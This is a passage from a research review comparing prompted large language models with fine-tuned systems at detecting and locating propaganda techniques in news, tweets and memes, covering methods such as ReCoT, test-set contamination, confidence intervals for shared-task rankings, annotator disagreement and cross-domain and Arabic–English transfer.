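Sprenkamp and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of the 14 techniques from 2020 appeared anywhere in a news article. The prompt gave one example of each technique. A second, chain-of-thought prompt also told the model to reason about the labels before giving them. The team tested GPT-4 on the 75 development articles and fine-tuned an older model, GPT-3, on the training articles.

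| System | Precision | Recall | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, examples only | 52.9 | 64.5 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4, examples and reasoning | 56.9 | 57.8 | 57.3 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned (best of three versions) | 44.4 | 44.0 | 44.2 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | not reported | not reported | 63.4 |

The RoBERTa score comes from a 2022 paper by Abdullah, Altiti and Obiedat, who used the official test articles. The labels for those articles aren't public. Their system cut each input to 120 tokens, far too few for a news article, so it was presumably identifying the technique used in phrases that the organisers had already marked. Its score is also close to 63.7, the winning score for that task in 2020.

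A system gets more credit for guessing common techniques when it labels whole articles. The development articles average more than four instances of loaded language each, so that label is usually correct. GPT-4 scored 93.6 on loaded language with the reasoning prompt. A program that gave the label to all 75 articles would score the same if 66 of them contained it. GPT-4 was erratic on rarer techniques, and with the reasoning prompt it scored zero on five of the 14 techniques, including flag-waving and appeal to fear.

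Sprenkamp and colleagues (2023) describe GPT-4's results in their abstract as comparable to the state of the art, but acknowledge in a note that the different test sets allow only a limited comparison. *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026) describes GPT-4's results as comparable to those of the 2020 competition.

### Finding the phrases

Jose and Greenstadt gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus the much harder task of finding each propaganda phrase and naming its technique. They tested only six techniques from the Propaganda Techniques Corpus (PTC), one at a time, and asked the models to return every phrase that fitted the technique's definition, in most cases with an explanation. They tried five kinds of prompt, with several wordings of most of them, and kept the wording that scored best. The table gives GPT-4's results with its best prompt, which included a worked example explaining why a phrase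 fits the definition.

| Technique | GPT-4 | 2019 corpus team's system | RoBERTa with CRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name calling | 31 | 0 | 74 |
| Loaded language | 22 | 40 | 80 |
| Doubt | 17 | 19 | 63 |
| Appeal to fear | 9 | 9 | 48 |
| Flag-waving | 11 | 8 | 82 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 9 | 11 | 60 |
| Average (macro-F1) | 16 | 14 | 67 |

The last column almost certainly shows only how well ApplicaAI's 2020 system named techniques in phrases that were already marked. That system scored 49.9 for finding phrases without naming the techniques, and the best 2019 system scored 24.9 for doing both. A score of 67 for both tasks together would have been a very large advance that nobody noticed at the time.

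The middle column is a fairer comparison, because the system in it was designed to find phrases and name their techniques together. GPT-4 beat it by two points on average, but only because the older system scored zero on name calling, the second most common technique in the corpus, which suggests something went wrong in that run. On the other five techniques, the older system averaged 17 and GPT-4 averaged 14.

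Greenstadt and Jose later showed that scores depend heavily on the task. When Jose and colleagues switched from finding phrases to deciding whether a sentence contained a given technique, their fine-tuned models' F1 on the same corpus rose from 30 to 82. They also balanced the classes, so the easier task may not explain the whole rise. The same paper cites a 2024 study by Szwoch and colleagues as further evidence that large language models do much worse than fine-tuned models.

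The clearest evidence of a real gap between prompted and fine-tuned models comes from Arabic. Hasanain, Ahmad and Alam (2024), in *Can GPT-4 Identify Propaganda?*, tested GPT-4 on ArPro, the dataset of Arabic news paragraphs, and found that it scored far below fine-tuned models. It also did poorly at finding spans in six other languages. Given only instructions, it scored 11.7 for finding and naming spans in Arabic. Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026), in *ProBel*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, which scored 42.1 on the same task and test texts.

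### Answers that the annotators did not choose

Prompted models often mark far more text than annotators do. In one of Jose and Greenstadt's tests, GPT-4 found 55% of the exaggerations that annotators had marked, but only 6% of the phrases it returned matched the annotators' markings. Jose and Greenstadt asked whether some of the rest were real examples that the annotators had missed, which is plausible because annotators of the 2019 corpus often overlooked techniques that a colleague had marked. But even if the annotators had missed as many exaggerations as they marked, and GPT-4 had found all the missed ones, only about 16% of the phrases it returned would have been correct.

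In *Council of LLMs*, Sharma, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined such disagreements in a simpler task. They gave six models definitions of the techniques and 200 sentences from the PTC, half of them with a marked technique. They counted a sentence as flagged if the model named any technique. The last column below shows the estimated F1 each model would have reached if only 24% of the sentences had contained a technique, roughly the share in the 2019 test articles.

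| Model | Marked sentences flagged | Unmarked sentences flagged | Estimated F1 at 24% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 90% | 39% | 57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B distilled version) | 95% | 44% | 57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 42% | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 45% | 56 |
| o3 | 96% | 55% | 52 |
| QwQ 32B | 97% | 56% | 52 |

In 2019 a fine-tuned BERT scored 58 on this task, and the corpus team's own system scored 61. The estimate is rough because it rests on 200 sentences and assumes the two sets of articles were similar, but it suggests that prompted models come close to an early fine-tuned model when they only have to judge sentences. In Arabic, where the task was to mark the right words and name the technique, GPT-4 was far behind.

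Sharma and colleagues read the models' reasons for flagging sentences that annotators had left unmarked, and found some defensible. One model labelled "What could possibly go wrong at Norwich?" as doubt, and the sarcastic question does seem to cast doubt on something. Other answers stretched a definition too far. One model treated the words "as a firearms expert" as an appeal to authority, though the sentence only reported what the expert had questioned. In one of the weakest cases, a model found loaded language in an invitation to complete a poll because the website's name, Freedom Outpost, contains the word "freedom".

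The paper gives no count of each kind of disagreement, so the examples can't show how far the scores understate the models' ability. To measure that, researchers could mix the models' extra answers with the original gold labels and ask new annotators to judge them all without knowing the source of each.

Fine-tuning also gives a model thousands of examples of where a particular group of annotators drew the line between strong writing and propaganda. This advantage has little to do with understanding rhetoric. When a prompted model has only the definition, which for loaded language covers any wording with a strong emotional effect, it can apply that definition sensibly and still label more text as propaganda than the annotators would.

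### Language models as annotators

Other researchers used large language models to help produce labels. In *GPT Assisted Annotation of Rhetorical and Linguistic Features*, Hamilton (2024) defined 22 features of persuasive language and labelled a small number of examples from an existing propaganda dataset. A version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on these examples then labelled the rest. It performed about as well as GPT-4 at a tenth of the cost. Hamilton's abstract compares the two models with each other, although Sharma and colleagues cite the paper as showing that GPT-4 matches human quality.

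Sharma and colleagues also tested whether models labelled better after seeing one another's answers. Each model received its own labels and reasons and those of two other models, then labelled the sentence again. On the PTC, this slightly helped the two lowest-scoring models, o3 and QwQ, and made the other four worse. The share of unmarked sentences that GPT-4.1 flagged rose from 42% to 53%. If models share a tendency to flag too many sentences, exchanging answers can reinforce it.

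Combining models with people seemed to work better. Sharma and colleagues had a dataset of journalists' posts on X in which two people had labelled each post and a third had settled the final label. When GPT-4o replaced the third person, its F1 was 84, compared with 76 when it worked alone. But it was given the first two people's labels, which had also informed the gold labels, so it already had much of the answer. Sharma and colleagues don't report the score from simply copying one of the two annotators, which would show how much GPT-4o contributed.

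The score was 79 when one annotator was human, the other was GPT-4.1, and GPT-4o acted as consolidator, settling the label. Sharma and colleagues also cite *Large Language Models for Propaganda Span Annotation* (Hasanain, Ahmad and Alam, 2023) as evidence that a language model can do the consolidator's job.

### Training models to explain their labels

A label alone doesn't help a reader judge whether a system is right, so *PropXplain* (Hasanain, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) pairs each yes-or-no label with a written explanation. Its dataset has about 21,000 Arabic texts and 6,000 English ones. OpenAI's o1 model wrote the explanations after receiving the correct labels, and three people rated the test-set explanations for qualities such as clarity and plausibility.

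The team then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to produce a label and an explanation. The table gives the macro-F1 that Kmainasi and colleagues report for the labels.

| System | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before fine-tuning | 58.8 | 56.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to label and explain | 76.0 | 67.5 |

Fine-tuning clearly helped, but the explanations may have added little. Kmainasi and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model to give only labels, and it scored 77.8 on the same Arabic test. AraBERT, a much smaller model that Arabic competition teams had used since 2022, scored 74.6.

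Scores for the explanations are harder to interpret. Researchers usually measure how similar an explanation is in meaning to a reference explanation, but explanations of propaganda labels tend to resemble one another. When Kmainasi and colleagues compared each reference explanation with a randomly chosen one in the same language, the similarity was 58 out of 100 in Arabic and 63 in English. Their fine-tuned models scored about nine points higher. High similarity also doesn't show that an explanation describes how the model reached its answer. A model trained on explanations written to fit a known label may learn to justify whatever label it chooses.

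### How ReCoT works

This problem led Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar (2026), in *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation*, to develop ReCoT, which they presented in October 2026. In ReCoT, the model has to write its reasoning first and then pick out the phrases. The method improves the examples in the prompt and leaves the model itself unchanged:

1. For each training article, the model writes out its reasoning about a technique and then lists the phrases it has found. It receives instructions but no examples. The results form a pool of reasoning texts.
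2. The program returns to each article and draws a few reasoning texts about other articles from the pool, usually two. The model uses these as examples and tries the article again.
3. The program compares the new phrases with the gold labels. If they score higher than the old ones, the new reasoning replaces the old in the pool. Otherwise the old version stays.
4. Each time a reasoning text improves, the program makes it more likely to serve as an example for other articles.
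5. After 25 rounds, the program puts between one and five texts from the pool into the prompt for each test article.

In step 4, the program adds 0.02 to the text's probability of selection, up to a maximum of 0.1, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. In a pool of 371 texts, each starts with a probability of about 0.0027, so a single improvement makes a text about eight times as likely to be chosen, although Afroz and colleagues describe the increase as small. A few early successes could therefore dominate the examples.

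The scoring rule gives partial credit for overlapping phrases. Afroz and colleagues chose it because early attempts often get only part of a phrase right, and an exact-match rule would reject these useful attempts.

### ReCoT's scores

Afroz and colleagues tested ReCoT on the PTC and on a new dataset of 1,266 English-language articles about two political disputes in India, one over a citizenship law and the other over farm policy. The new dataset has 3,922 labelled phrases and covers 20 techniques. The table gives F1 averaged across techniques, calculated with the team's own overlap measure.

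| Method | Model | Indian news | PTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Mistral Small 3.2 | 41.2 | 23.5 |
| ReCoT, three examples | Mistral Small 3.2 | 36.4 | 15.5 |
| ReCoT, four examples | Qwen3 32B | 32.6 | 20.0 |
| One labelled example | Mistral Small 3.2 | 31.8 | 20.0 |
| GEPA, a method that rewrites prompts automatically | Mistral Small 3.2 | 29.6 | 23.3 |
| Instructions only | Mistral Small 3.2 | 26.3 | 18.7 |
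| aschern (2020) | RoBERTa | 20.5 | 17.4 |
| Hitachi (2020) | Several models | 18.0 | 9.3 |

On the Indian articles, ReCoT beat the other ways of prompting Mistral and came within five points of fine-tuning. On the PTC, it did no better than simpler methods. Afroz and colleagues emphasise that ReCoT reached 85% of the fine-tuned model's score on the PTC, but Mistral also reached 85% with one labelled example in the prompt, and GEPA reached 99%.

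They blame the PTC's variety of subjects. ReCoT's examples are drawn at random, so a test article about the US military might be paired with reasoning about plague in Madagascar. All the Indian articles are about the same two disputes, so their examples are usually relevant. One of the team's own experiments casts doubt on this explanation. When they used reasoning about the Indian disputes as examples for the PTC, the average score was between 18.5 and 22.4, better than Mistral had done with reasoning from the PTC, even though the Indian examples must have been at least as far from the subjects of the test articles.

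The comparison with the 2020 competition systems is weak. Hitachi had scored 52 for finding phrases and 63 for naming them, which suggests roughly 30 for both tasks combined, but it scored only 9 on the PTC in the new run. That score counts every technique equally. Weighting the techniques by frequency raised it only to 12. The version of the system used in the new run may not have worked as well as the original.

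Under the 2020 competition's partial-credit formula, GPT-4o mini scored 17.0 on the PTC with a single labelled example, higher than the fine-tuned Mistral model's 12.7. Whether fine-tuning is an upper bound, as Afroz and colleagues call it, therefore depends on the measure.

ReCoT did raise the share of reasoning texts that the dataset's annotators judged good at keeping to the intended technique, from none initially to 83% in the final round. But ReCoT accepts or rejects reasoning based only on the phrases the model picks after it, so the reasoning could still be irrelevant to the model's choice. One way to check would be to replace the reasoning with a faulty version and see whether the model picks different phrases.

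### Models may have seen the test data

Large language models train on text from the internet, which may include public test sets. This overlap, called contamination, can raise a model's score above what it would get on new material. The PTC is particularly exposed because the articles Da San Martino and colleagues collected date from mid-2017 to early 2019, and researchers have shared the labels for the training and development sets for years. Sprenkamp and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the development articles, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed what GPT-4 trained on.

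Test results are less compromised if a model saw the articles in training than if it saw their labels. The labels are stored separately as character positions, which mean little without the article, although research papers and code often print labelled phrases in full. GPT-4 scored low on finding phrases, so it probably had not memorised the answers. Seeing some of them could still have helped, especially with the easier task of listing an article's techniques.

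Neither Sprenkamp and colleagues nor Jose and Greenstadt report a check for contamination. The labels of the 2020 test articles were never made public, so the organisers could compare a model's score on those articles with its score on the development articles. But the test articles have more labels for their length, so a difference between the scores wouldn't prove contamination. A cleaner test would be to label recent articles and score the models before publishing the labels.

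### Newer models

Kmainasi and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest models in these studies, without labelled examples. When told to reason first, GPT-5 scored 65 in Arabic and 66 in English at detecting whether a text contained any propaganda technique, compared with 76 and 74 for a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-5 scored 22 at finding the spans in Arabic texts that used a technique and naming the technique, nearly double GPT-4's score on the same texts but only about half the best fine-tuned score.

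The yes-or-no results also suggest that a prompted model's score depends heavily on how readily it answers "yes". Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 67 in Arabic, beating GPT-5, but only 44 in English, below the 47 expected from a coin toss. Its threshold for answering "yes" probably happened to suit the Arabic texts, 64% of which contain a technique, but not the English texts, 28% of which do. Greater skill at recognizing Arabic propaganda is an unlikely explanation for its lead over GPT-5.

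Stronger models than GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were available by December 2026, so these published scores don't show how well current models detect propaganda techniques.

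## Whether rankings and yearly gains show progress

The winning score for detecting propaganda techniques was 24.9 in 2019, 63.7 in 2020 and 74.6 in 2024. These scores come from three different tests, so the increase may not reflect rapid progress. The table lists the main tasks that involved finding techniques, naming them or both, with scores on a 0-to-100 scale.

| Competition | Job | Techniques | Texts | Measure | Winning score |
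|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP4IF 2019 | Find and name | 18 | Spans in English news | F1, partial credit | 24.9 |
| SemEval 2020 | Find | 14, not named | Spans in English news | F1, partial credit | 51.7 |
| SemEval 2020 | Name | 14 | Marked phrases in English news | Micro-F1 | 63.7 |
| SemEval 2021 | Name | 22 | Whole English memes | Micro-F1 | 58.1 |
| WANLP 2022 | Name | 20 | Arabic tweets | Micro-F1 | 64.9 |
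| WANLP 2022 | Find and name | 20 | Spans in Arabic tweets | F1, partial credit | 39.6 |
| SemEval 2023 | Name | 23 | News paragraphs, nine languages | Micro-F1 | 26 to 55 (winner of six languages) |
| ArAIEval 2023 | Name | 23 | Arabic tweets and paragraphs | Micro-F1 | 56.7 |
| DIPROMATS 2023 | Name | 15 | English diplomats' tweets | Rescaled ICM | 92.5 |
| SemEval 2024 | Name | 22 | Whole English memes | Hierarchical F1 | 74.6 |
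| ArAIEval 2024 | Find and name | 23 | Spans in Arabic tweets and paragraphs | F1, partial credit | 30.0 |
| CheckThat! 2024 | Find and name | 23 | Spans in news, five languages | F1, generous partial credit | 9.2 to 30.1 |
| UNLP 2025 | Name | 10 | Telegram posts | Macro-F1 | 49.4 |
| Slavic NLP 2025 | Name | 25 | Paragraphs, five languages | Micro-F1 | 30 to 49 |

No two rows have the same task, techniques, texts and measure. The two meme tasks come close, with the same 22 techniques, but they used different measures. The best score for Arabic spans fell from 39.6 to 30.0 in two years, but the list of techniques had grown and the texts now included news paragraphs as well as tweets, so the drop doesn't mean that systems got worse.

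That leaves two useful comparisons, one between teams in the same edition and one between old and new systems on an unchanged test set.

### The jump between 2019 and 2020

The best score rose from 24.88 in 2019 to 51.74 for finding phrases and 63.74 for naming techniques in 2020, mostly because the organizers split the task into these two parts. Merging the rarest techniques probably also raised the naming score.

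Multiplying the two 2020 scores gives a rough estimate of 33 points for the leading systems on finding and naming phrases together (0.5174 × 0.6374 ≈ 0.33). The product would be exact only if both scores were simple success rates and systems named techniques equally well in the phrases they found and in the gold phrases. The phrases that a system finds are probably easier to name than the rest, which would make 33 too low. But the naming systems received exact boundaries and hints about repetition from the gold phrases, which would make it too high.

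On the 2019 corpus, BERT scored 37.90 for finding phrases and 21.39, or 56% as much, when it also had to name the techniques. Applying that ratio to 51.74 gives a second estimate of about 29.

On these estimates, the improvement on the joint task was 4 to 8 points, not 27 or 39. Better systems may not account for all of that improvement, because the 2020 test used new articles with more thorough labels.

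### How much of a ranking is luck

ApplicaAI won the 2020 naming task with a score of 63.74, ahead of aschern with 63.30 and Hitachi with 63.13. The test had 1,790 snippets, of which the three teams named 1,141, 1,133 and 1,130 correctly, so first and third place differed by 11 snippets.

Another 1,790 snippets from similar articles would have produced slightly different scores. The standard error measures the typical size of such variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for tests on which each answer is simply right or wrong, where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions:

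standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For ApplicaAI, p is 0.6374 and n is 1,790, so the standard error is about 1.1 points and the 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors in each direction) runs from 61.5 to 66.0. The scores of aschern and Hitachi are well inside this interval, while NoPropaganda's fourth-place score of 59.83 is below it.

Overlapping intervals don't prove that two systems are equally good, because all the teams labelled the same snippets. If the test happened to contain many hard snippets, it lowered everybody's score. A paired test removes this shared luck by looking at the difference between two systems on each snippet. Miller's formula for the standard error of the difference between systems A and B is:

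√(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × r × SE(A) × SE(B))

Here r is the correlation between the two systems' results, which is high if they tend to get the same snippets right. The table applies the formula to two systems that each have a standard error of 1.14 points.

| Correlation | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant gap (5% level) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
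| 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A paired test could therefore separate ApplicaAI from aschern only if their results were almost identical, with a correlation of about 0.98. One system would then be right and the other wrong on only about 16 snippets, and ApplicaAI would be right on 12 of them.

The leaders almost certainly differed more than that. Before the organisers fixed the scoring bug, a majority vote of the three systems got about 28 more snippets right than ApplicaAI alone, so there must have been at least that many that ApplicaAI got wrong and another leader got right. The order of the top three was probably due to chance.

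The uncertainty is also larger than these figures suggest, because the formula treats the 1,790 snippets as independent. They come from 90 articles, about 20 from each, and snippets from one article share a writer and a subject, so a system that misunderstands a sarcastic columnist may get most of that column wrong. If results within an article had a correlation of just 0.05, the standard error would rise from 1.1 to about 1.6 points. When Miller allowed for such grouping in existing tests of language models, the standard error tripled on one reading test, which had 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and rose by only 10% on another.

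Randomness in training also affects scores. When ApplicaAI reran the same span-finding design, its scores differed by more than the gap between first and second place in that task. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, found that researchers substantially underestimate how much scores vary unless they account for variation from both the model and the test data.

Some later wins were equally narrow. HTE won the 2023 Arabic yes-or-no task by three texts out of 503, or about 0.6 points. The standard error of a single score was about 1.9 points.

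### Significance testing in shared tasks

The 2020 overview gives scores to two decimal places without error bars, which is common. *Significant Improvements over the State of the Art?* (2021), a case study of a document-search leaderboard, describes the lack of significance testing as a shortcoming of many, if not most, leaderboards.

There is rarely a simple formula for the uncertainty of macro-F1 or span scores, but organisers can estimate it with the bootstrap. They draw a new test set at random from the existing one, allowing the same text to appear more than once, and recalculate every team's score. After repeating this thousands of times, they can see how often one team beats another.

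Nava-Muñoz, Graff and Escalante (2024), in *Analysis of Systems' Performance in Natural Language Processing Competitions*, did this 10,000 times for eight competitions at IberLEF, the series that also hosted DIPROMATS. None of the eight was about propaganda, but several involved similar judgments, such as whether a post is sexist or aggressive. In 21 of the 24 rankings they analysed, at least one other entry was statistically tied with the winner. Among the ten best entries for detecting sexism in English, 41 of the 45 pairs were tied, even though the test had 2,208 posts.

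Some of the ties are between two entries from the same team, which makes the result less striking. A tie also means only that the test couldn't separate two systems, and a larger test set might have done so. Nava-Muñoz and colleagues point out that comparing the winner with many rivals will produce some significant differences by chance. Correcting for this makes the test stricter and so increases the number of ties.

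A few researchers now include this uncertainty in their rankings. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026), which covers a shared task on false statements by models that process images, gives each team a range of plausible ranks and warns that the order of neighbouring teams is often not robust. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) treats the leading systems as a band instead of ranking them strictly. In *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, Bestgen (2022) proposes replacing claims of "state of the art" with confidence intervals for the difference between two systems, which would show how large an improvement might be as well as whether it exists.

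The organisers of the propaganda competitions could run the same analysis on past editions if they kept the teams' answers. For news, they should resample whole articles instead of single snippets, to account for snippets being grouped by article.

### Gains on an unchanged test

The 2020 naming task is the fairest test of progress because the organisers never released the test labels and continued to score new systems on the same 1,790 snippets.

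Chen and Dhingra (2023), in *Hierarchical Multi-Instance Multi-Label Learning for Detecting Propaganda Techniques*, submitted a RoBERTa model designed to improve on the 2020 systems in two ways. Those systems had labelled one phrase at a time, although the techniques in an article are related. For example, flag-waving often follows a slogan. The new model processed up to 512 tokens of an article at once, with markers around every phrase, and labelled all the phrases together. It was also trained to answer the questions in the annotators' flowchart, such as whether a phrase appeals to emotion, and it combined those answers with its direct prediction of the technique.

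| System | Type | Score on the 2020 test |
|---|---|---|
| ApplicaAI (2020) | Ensemble | 63.74 |
| aschern (2020) | Ensemble | 63.30 |
| Hitachi (2020) | Ensemble | 63.13 |
| Chen and Dhingra (2023) | Single model | 62.79 |
| Chen and Dhingra (2023), without the flowchart | Single model | 62.18 |
| NoPropaganda (2020) | Single model | 59.83 |

Three years after the competition, the new model was the best single model on the leaderboard, about three points above NoPropaganda, but the 2020 ensembles still scored higher. A single model takes less compute to run than an ensemble, so this is still a modest improvement.

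Chen and Dhingra also report a gain of 2.47 points, from 70.12 to 72.59, over the model from ApplicaAI, the 2020 winner. They divided the training and development data into six parts and tested on each in turn. They compared their system with their own copy of ApplicaAI's simplest model, without the improvements ApplicaAI added later. ApplicaAI's paper gives 71.9 for that model, apparently with the same procedure, which would reduce the gain to 0.7 points. The copy's score also varied considerably between the six parts, with a standard deviation of 2.06 points.

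*Unmasking Propaganda* reported a new state of the art on the 2020 naming task in October 2026, with 63.18 for a fine-tuned DeBERTa model and 63.62 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both scores are below ApplicaAI's corrected 63.74, and they come from a different task, listing all the techniques in a whole article. The paper calls them macro-F1, but the precision and recall it gives for Gemini show that 63.62 is the micro-F1. Averaging Gemini's published scores for the 14 techniques gives a macro-F1 of about 52.

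The same paper provides some evidence that prompted models have improved, because every model received the same articles and prompt. Scores for Google's models rose from 37.2 for Gemini 1.0 Pro to 46.3 for 1.5 Pro and 63.6 for 2.5 Flash. Scores for OpenAI's models rose from 42.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 51.6 for GPT-4 Turbo and 61.0 for GPT-4.1.

The published recall figures imply 358 correct labels in total. If the articles were the 75 from the development set, a program that listed all 14 techniques for every article would score 51. Eight of the 17 models scored lower than that. The newest models scored 10 to 13 points higher, but the development set's labels are public and may have been in their training data.

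There is less evidence of progress on the combined task of finding and naming propaganda techniques. In 2026, a 24-billion-parameter model fine-tuned by Afroz and colleagues scored 19.5 on the Propaganda Techniques Corpus under the 2020 partial-credit formula, with techniques weighted by frequency. The 2019 winner had scored 24.88. The two scores were calculated on different articles and averaged differently, so they don't prove a decline, but they give no sign of a large advance either.

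Other papers compare a new method only with their own baseline. *Discourse Structures Guided Fine-grained Propaganda Identification* (2023), for instance, reports that information about how sentences relate to one another raised F1 by 4.8 points. This is good evidence that the information helped that model, but weaker evidence of progress in the field, because a modest baseline is easier to improve than the best existing system.

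### Whether annotators' disagreements limit the scores

Part of the gap between 64 and 100 may be impossible to close. Suppose a second group of annotators would have labeled a fifth of the snippets differently. Those labels would depend on who did the annotating, which a system can't predict from the text. Even an ideal system would then score only about 80, and a small lead near that limit might come from imitating one group's habits.

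The low agreement between annotators of the Propaganda Techniques Corpus makes this plausible. A counterargument is that agreement between annotators working alone understates the quality of the gold labels, which they settled together. If two annotators each notice a random half of the techniques in an article, only half of each person's marks will match the other's, but together they will have found three-quarters of the techniques. Experts also gave the 2020 test labels an extra round of review.

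Consolidation corrects oversights well, but it doesn't remove differences in how people distinguish strong writing from propaganda. Two groups discussing the same case might reach opposite decisions, and nobody has measured how often that happens with these articles. *Unmasking Propaganda* cites an average agreement of 0.6 as evidence of the corpus's quality, but Da San Martino and colleagues obtained that figure by comparing annotators with the final labels, which the annotators had helped to write.

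A second group of annotators could provide a direct, though rough, measure of how well people can do under the competition's rules. They would label the 90 test articles, consolidate their labels without seeing the first group's, and receive a score like any other entrant. At the pace of the original annotators, this would take only about 80 hours of work.

Annotator disagreement probably limits scores more for finding phrases than for naming techniques. The original annotators disagreed mostly about whether to mark a phrase, and much less about which technique it used. Disagreement is therefore a weaker explanation for the lack of progress on the naming test, where the organisers supply the phrases.

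Direct evidence also shows that systems were making avoidable mistakes. In *Transformers*, Chernyavskiy, Ilvovsky and Nakov (2021) looked for errors caused by the design of models such as RoBERTa. In span finding, about 3.5% of the predicted word labels broke the rules of the labelling scheme. Models also included the opening quotation mark of a phrase but left out the closing one. Some of these cases were annotators' errors, but the great majority were the model's. The researchers had used two fixes as team aschern in 2020, a conditional random field and a punctuation rule, and these raised RoBERTa's score from 46.91 to 48.87.

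In technique naming, five additions raised the score on the development set from 62.08 to 67.07.

| Addition | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Length of the phrase and an average of its word representations | 0.19 |
| Different labels for a phrase listed more than once | 1.23 |
| No combinations of nested techniques that are absent from the training data | 0.19 |
| A rule for repeated phrases | 3.20 |
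| A list of phrases from the training data with their techniques | 0.18 |

Better modelling could therefore still add about five points without any change to the labels. But 4.43 of those points came from the rule for repetition and the treatment of duplicate entries, both of which use hints that a system wouldn't have outside the competition. The other three additions together contributed 0.56 points.

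Models and labels could both be improved, as one team concluded in *Inno at SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020). One way to improve the labels is to publish every annotator's original marks alongside the consolidated version. If two of three annotators consider a phrase loaded language, its label could be 0.67 instead of 1, and a system would get the most credit for predicting a probability close to 0.67. SemEval ran tasks on this principle, called Learning with Disagreements, in 2021 and 2023.

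This approach keeps information that consolidation discards, and it avoids penalising a system for giving uncertain predictions where people are unsure. But it also treats oversights as differences of opinion. Oversights probably explain about half of the marks that only one annotator made in the Propaganda Techniques Corpus. Publishing the marks from before and after the discussion would let researchers tell the two apart.

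### The case for shared tasks

Nearly all the evidence in this comparison exists because of shared tasks. Chen and Dhingra could compare their model with systems from 2020 because the organisers had kept the test labels secret and the scoring program running. If every team had collected its own articles, nobody could have noticed that the best score had not changed after three years of work.

A competition also tests many ideas at once on the same data. Luck may explain the order of the top three in 2020, but it probably doesn't explain the gap of 3.3 points between third and fourth place, and it certainly doesn't explain the 43 points between first and last. Researchers could reasonably conclude that combining several fine-tuned Transformers worked better than the alternatives of the time. Public baselines are also useful because they show how much entrants have added to a standard method.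 In 2025 the entrants had added little in most of the Slavic languages, where the organisers' fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa came close to the best entry.

The competitions have also produced data that a single research group would have struggled to pay for. In 2019, phrase-level labels existed only for English news. By 2025, competitions on propaganda techniques had covered at least 16 languages, including Georgian, Macedonian and Slovene. Changing the texts and languages makes yearly scores harder to compare, but it also keeps researchers from spending years on the habits of a few dozen English-language news outlets.

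Organisers could use new data and still keep scores comparable by asking teams in each new edition to run their systems on an older hidden test set as well, without counting the result in the ranking. The 2020 test would suit English news. This would take teams little extra work, and after a few editions the scores would form a continuous series, which the winning scores only appear to provide.

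## Whether the detectors work outside their own test sets

In everyday use, a detector has to handle outlets, subjects and writers that were not in its training data. The article classifiers of 2017 and 2019 performed poorly on articles from unfamiliar outlets. Most articles in the Propaganda Techniques Corpus (PTC) came from 13 outlets, so a good score on it is little evidence that a detector would work on the rest of the press.

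### From news to tweets and speeches

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Domain Learning for Classifying Propaganda in Online Contents*, trained classifiers on one kind of text (news, tweets or speeches) and tested them on another. The news came from the 2019 datathon. The tweets were a mix of posts from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian influence operation, and ordinary posts. They treated speeches by Joseph Goebbels and Donald Trump as more propagandistic than those by Winston Churchill and Barack Obama. The table gives F1 for their simplest classifier, logistic regression, with training data in the rows and test data in the columns.

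| Trained on | News articles | News sentences | Tweets | Speech sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93.0 | 61.9 | 50.6 | 51.6 |
| News sentences | 67.4 | 67.7 | 46.6 | 46.7 |
| Tweets | 29.8 | 59.2 | 81.7 | 59.6 |
| Speech sentences | 1.0 | 40.8 | 57.0 | 86.5 |

Wang and colleagues balanced each dataset so that half of it was propaganda, which means a program that labelled everything as propaganda would score 66.7. Only one transfer score in the table is higher, by less than a point, though they call many of the transfer results reasonably good. They also tried three other methods, including a neural network they had designed for transfer. The best score by any method was 68.8, excluding transfer between single sentences and whole texts of the same speeches.

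Some of the lost performance probably never came from detecting propaganda. The influence operation's tweets date from 2016 and the ordinary ones from 2009, so a classifier could separate them by each year's topics. The speeches were labeled by speaker, much as the articles in the older data were labeled by outlet. When Wang and colleagues removed proper nouns, the score on tweets fell from 81.7 to 76.2, and they concluded that the models had partly learned topics.

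A classifier trained on news articles scored 61.9 on news sentences, but adding tweets and speeches to the training text lowered the score to 54.2. Liu and colleagues had more success training a model first on the kind of text it would be tested on and adding the other kinds afterwards, though the benefit shrank in some settings.

### Between Arabic and English

Wang and colleagues used methods that are now old, and a modern language model might transfer better. Kmainasi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 on Arabic texts, English texts or both, all labelled with the same 23 techniques. They then tested each version in both languages. The yes-or-no scores below are macro-F1 and the naming scores are micro-F1.

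| Fine-tuned on | Arabic, yes or no | Arabic, naming | English, yes or no | English, naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (instructions only) | 43.9 | 23.8 | 68.3 | 12.5 |
| Arabic | 76.7 | 56.0 | 60.7 | 27.2 |
| English | 40.0 | 4.7 | 71.2 | 26.8 |
| Both | 76.3 | 57.5 | 73.5 | 27.2 |
| Always the most common label | 38.0 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 16.2 |

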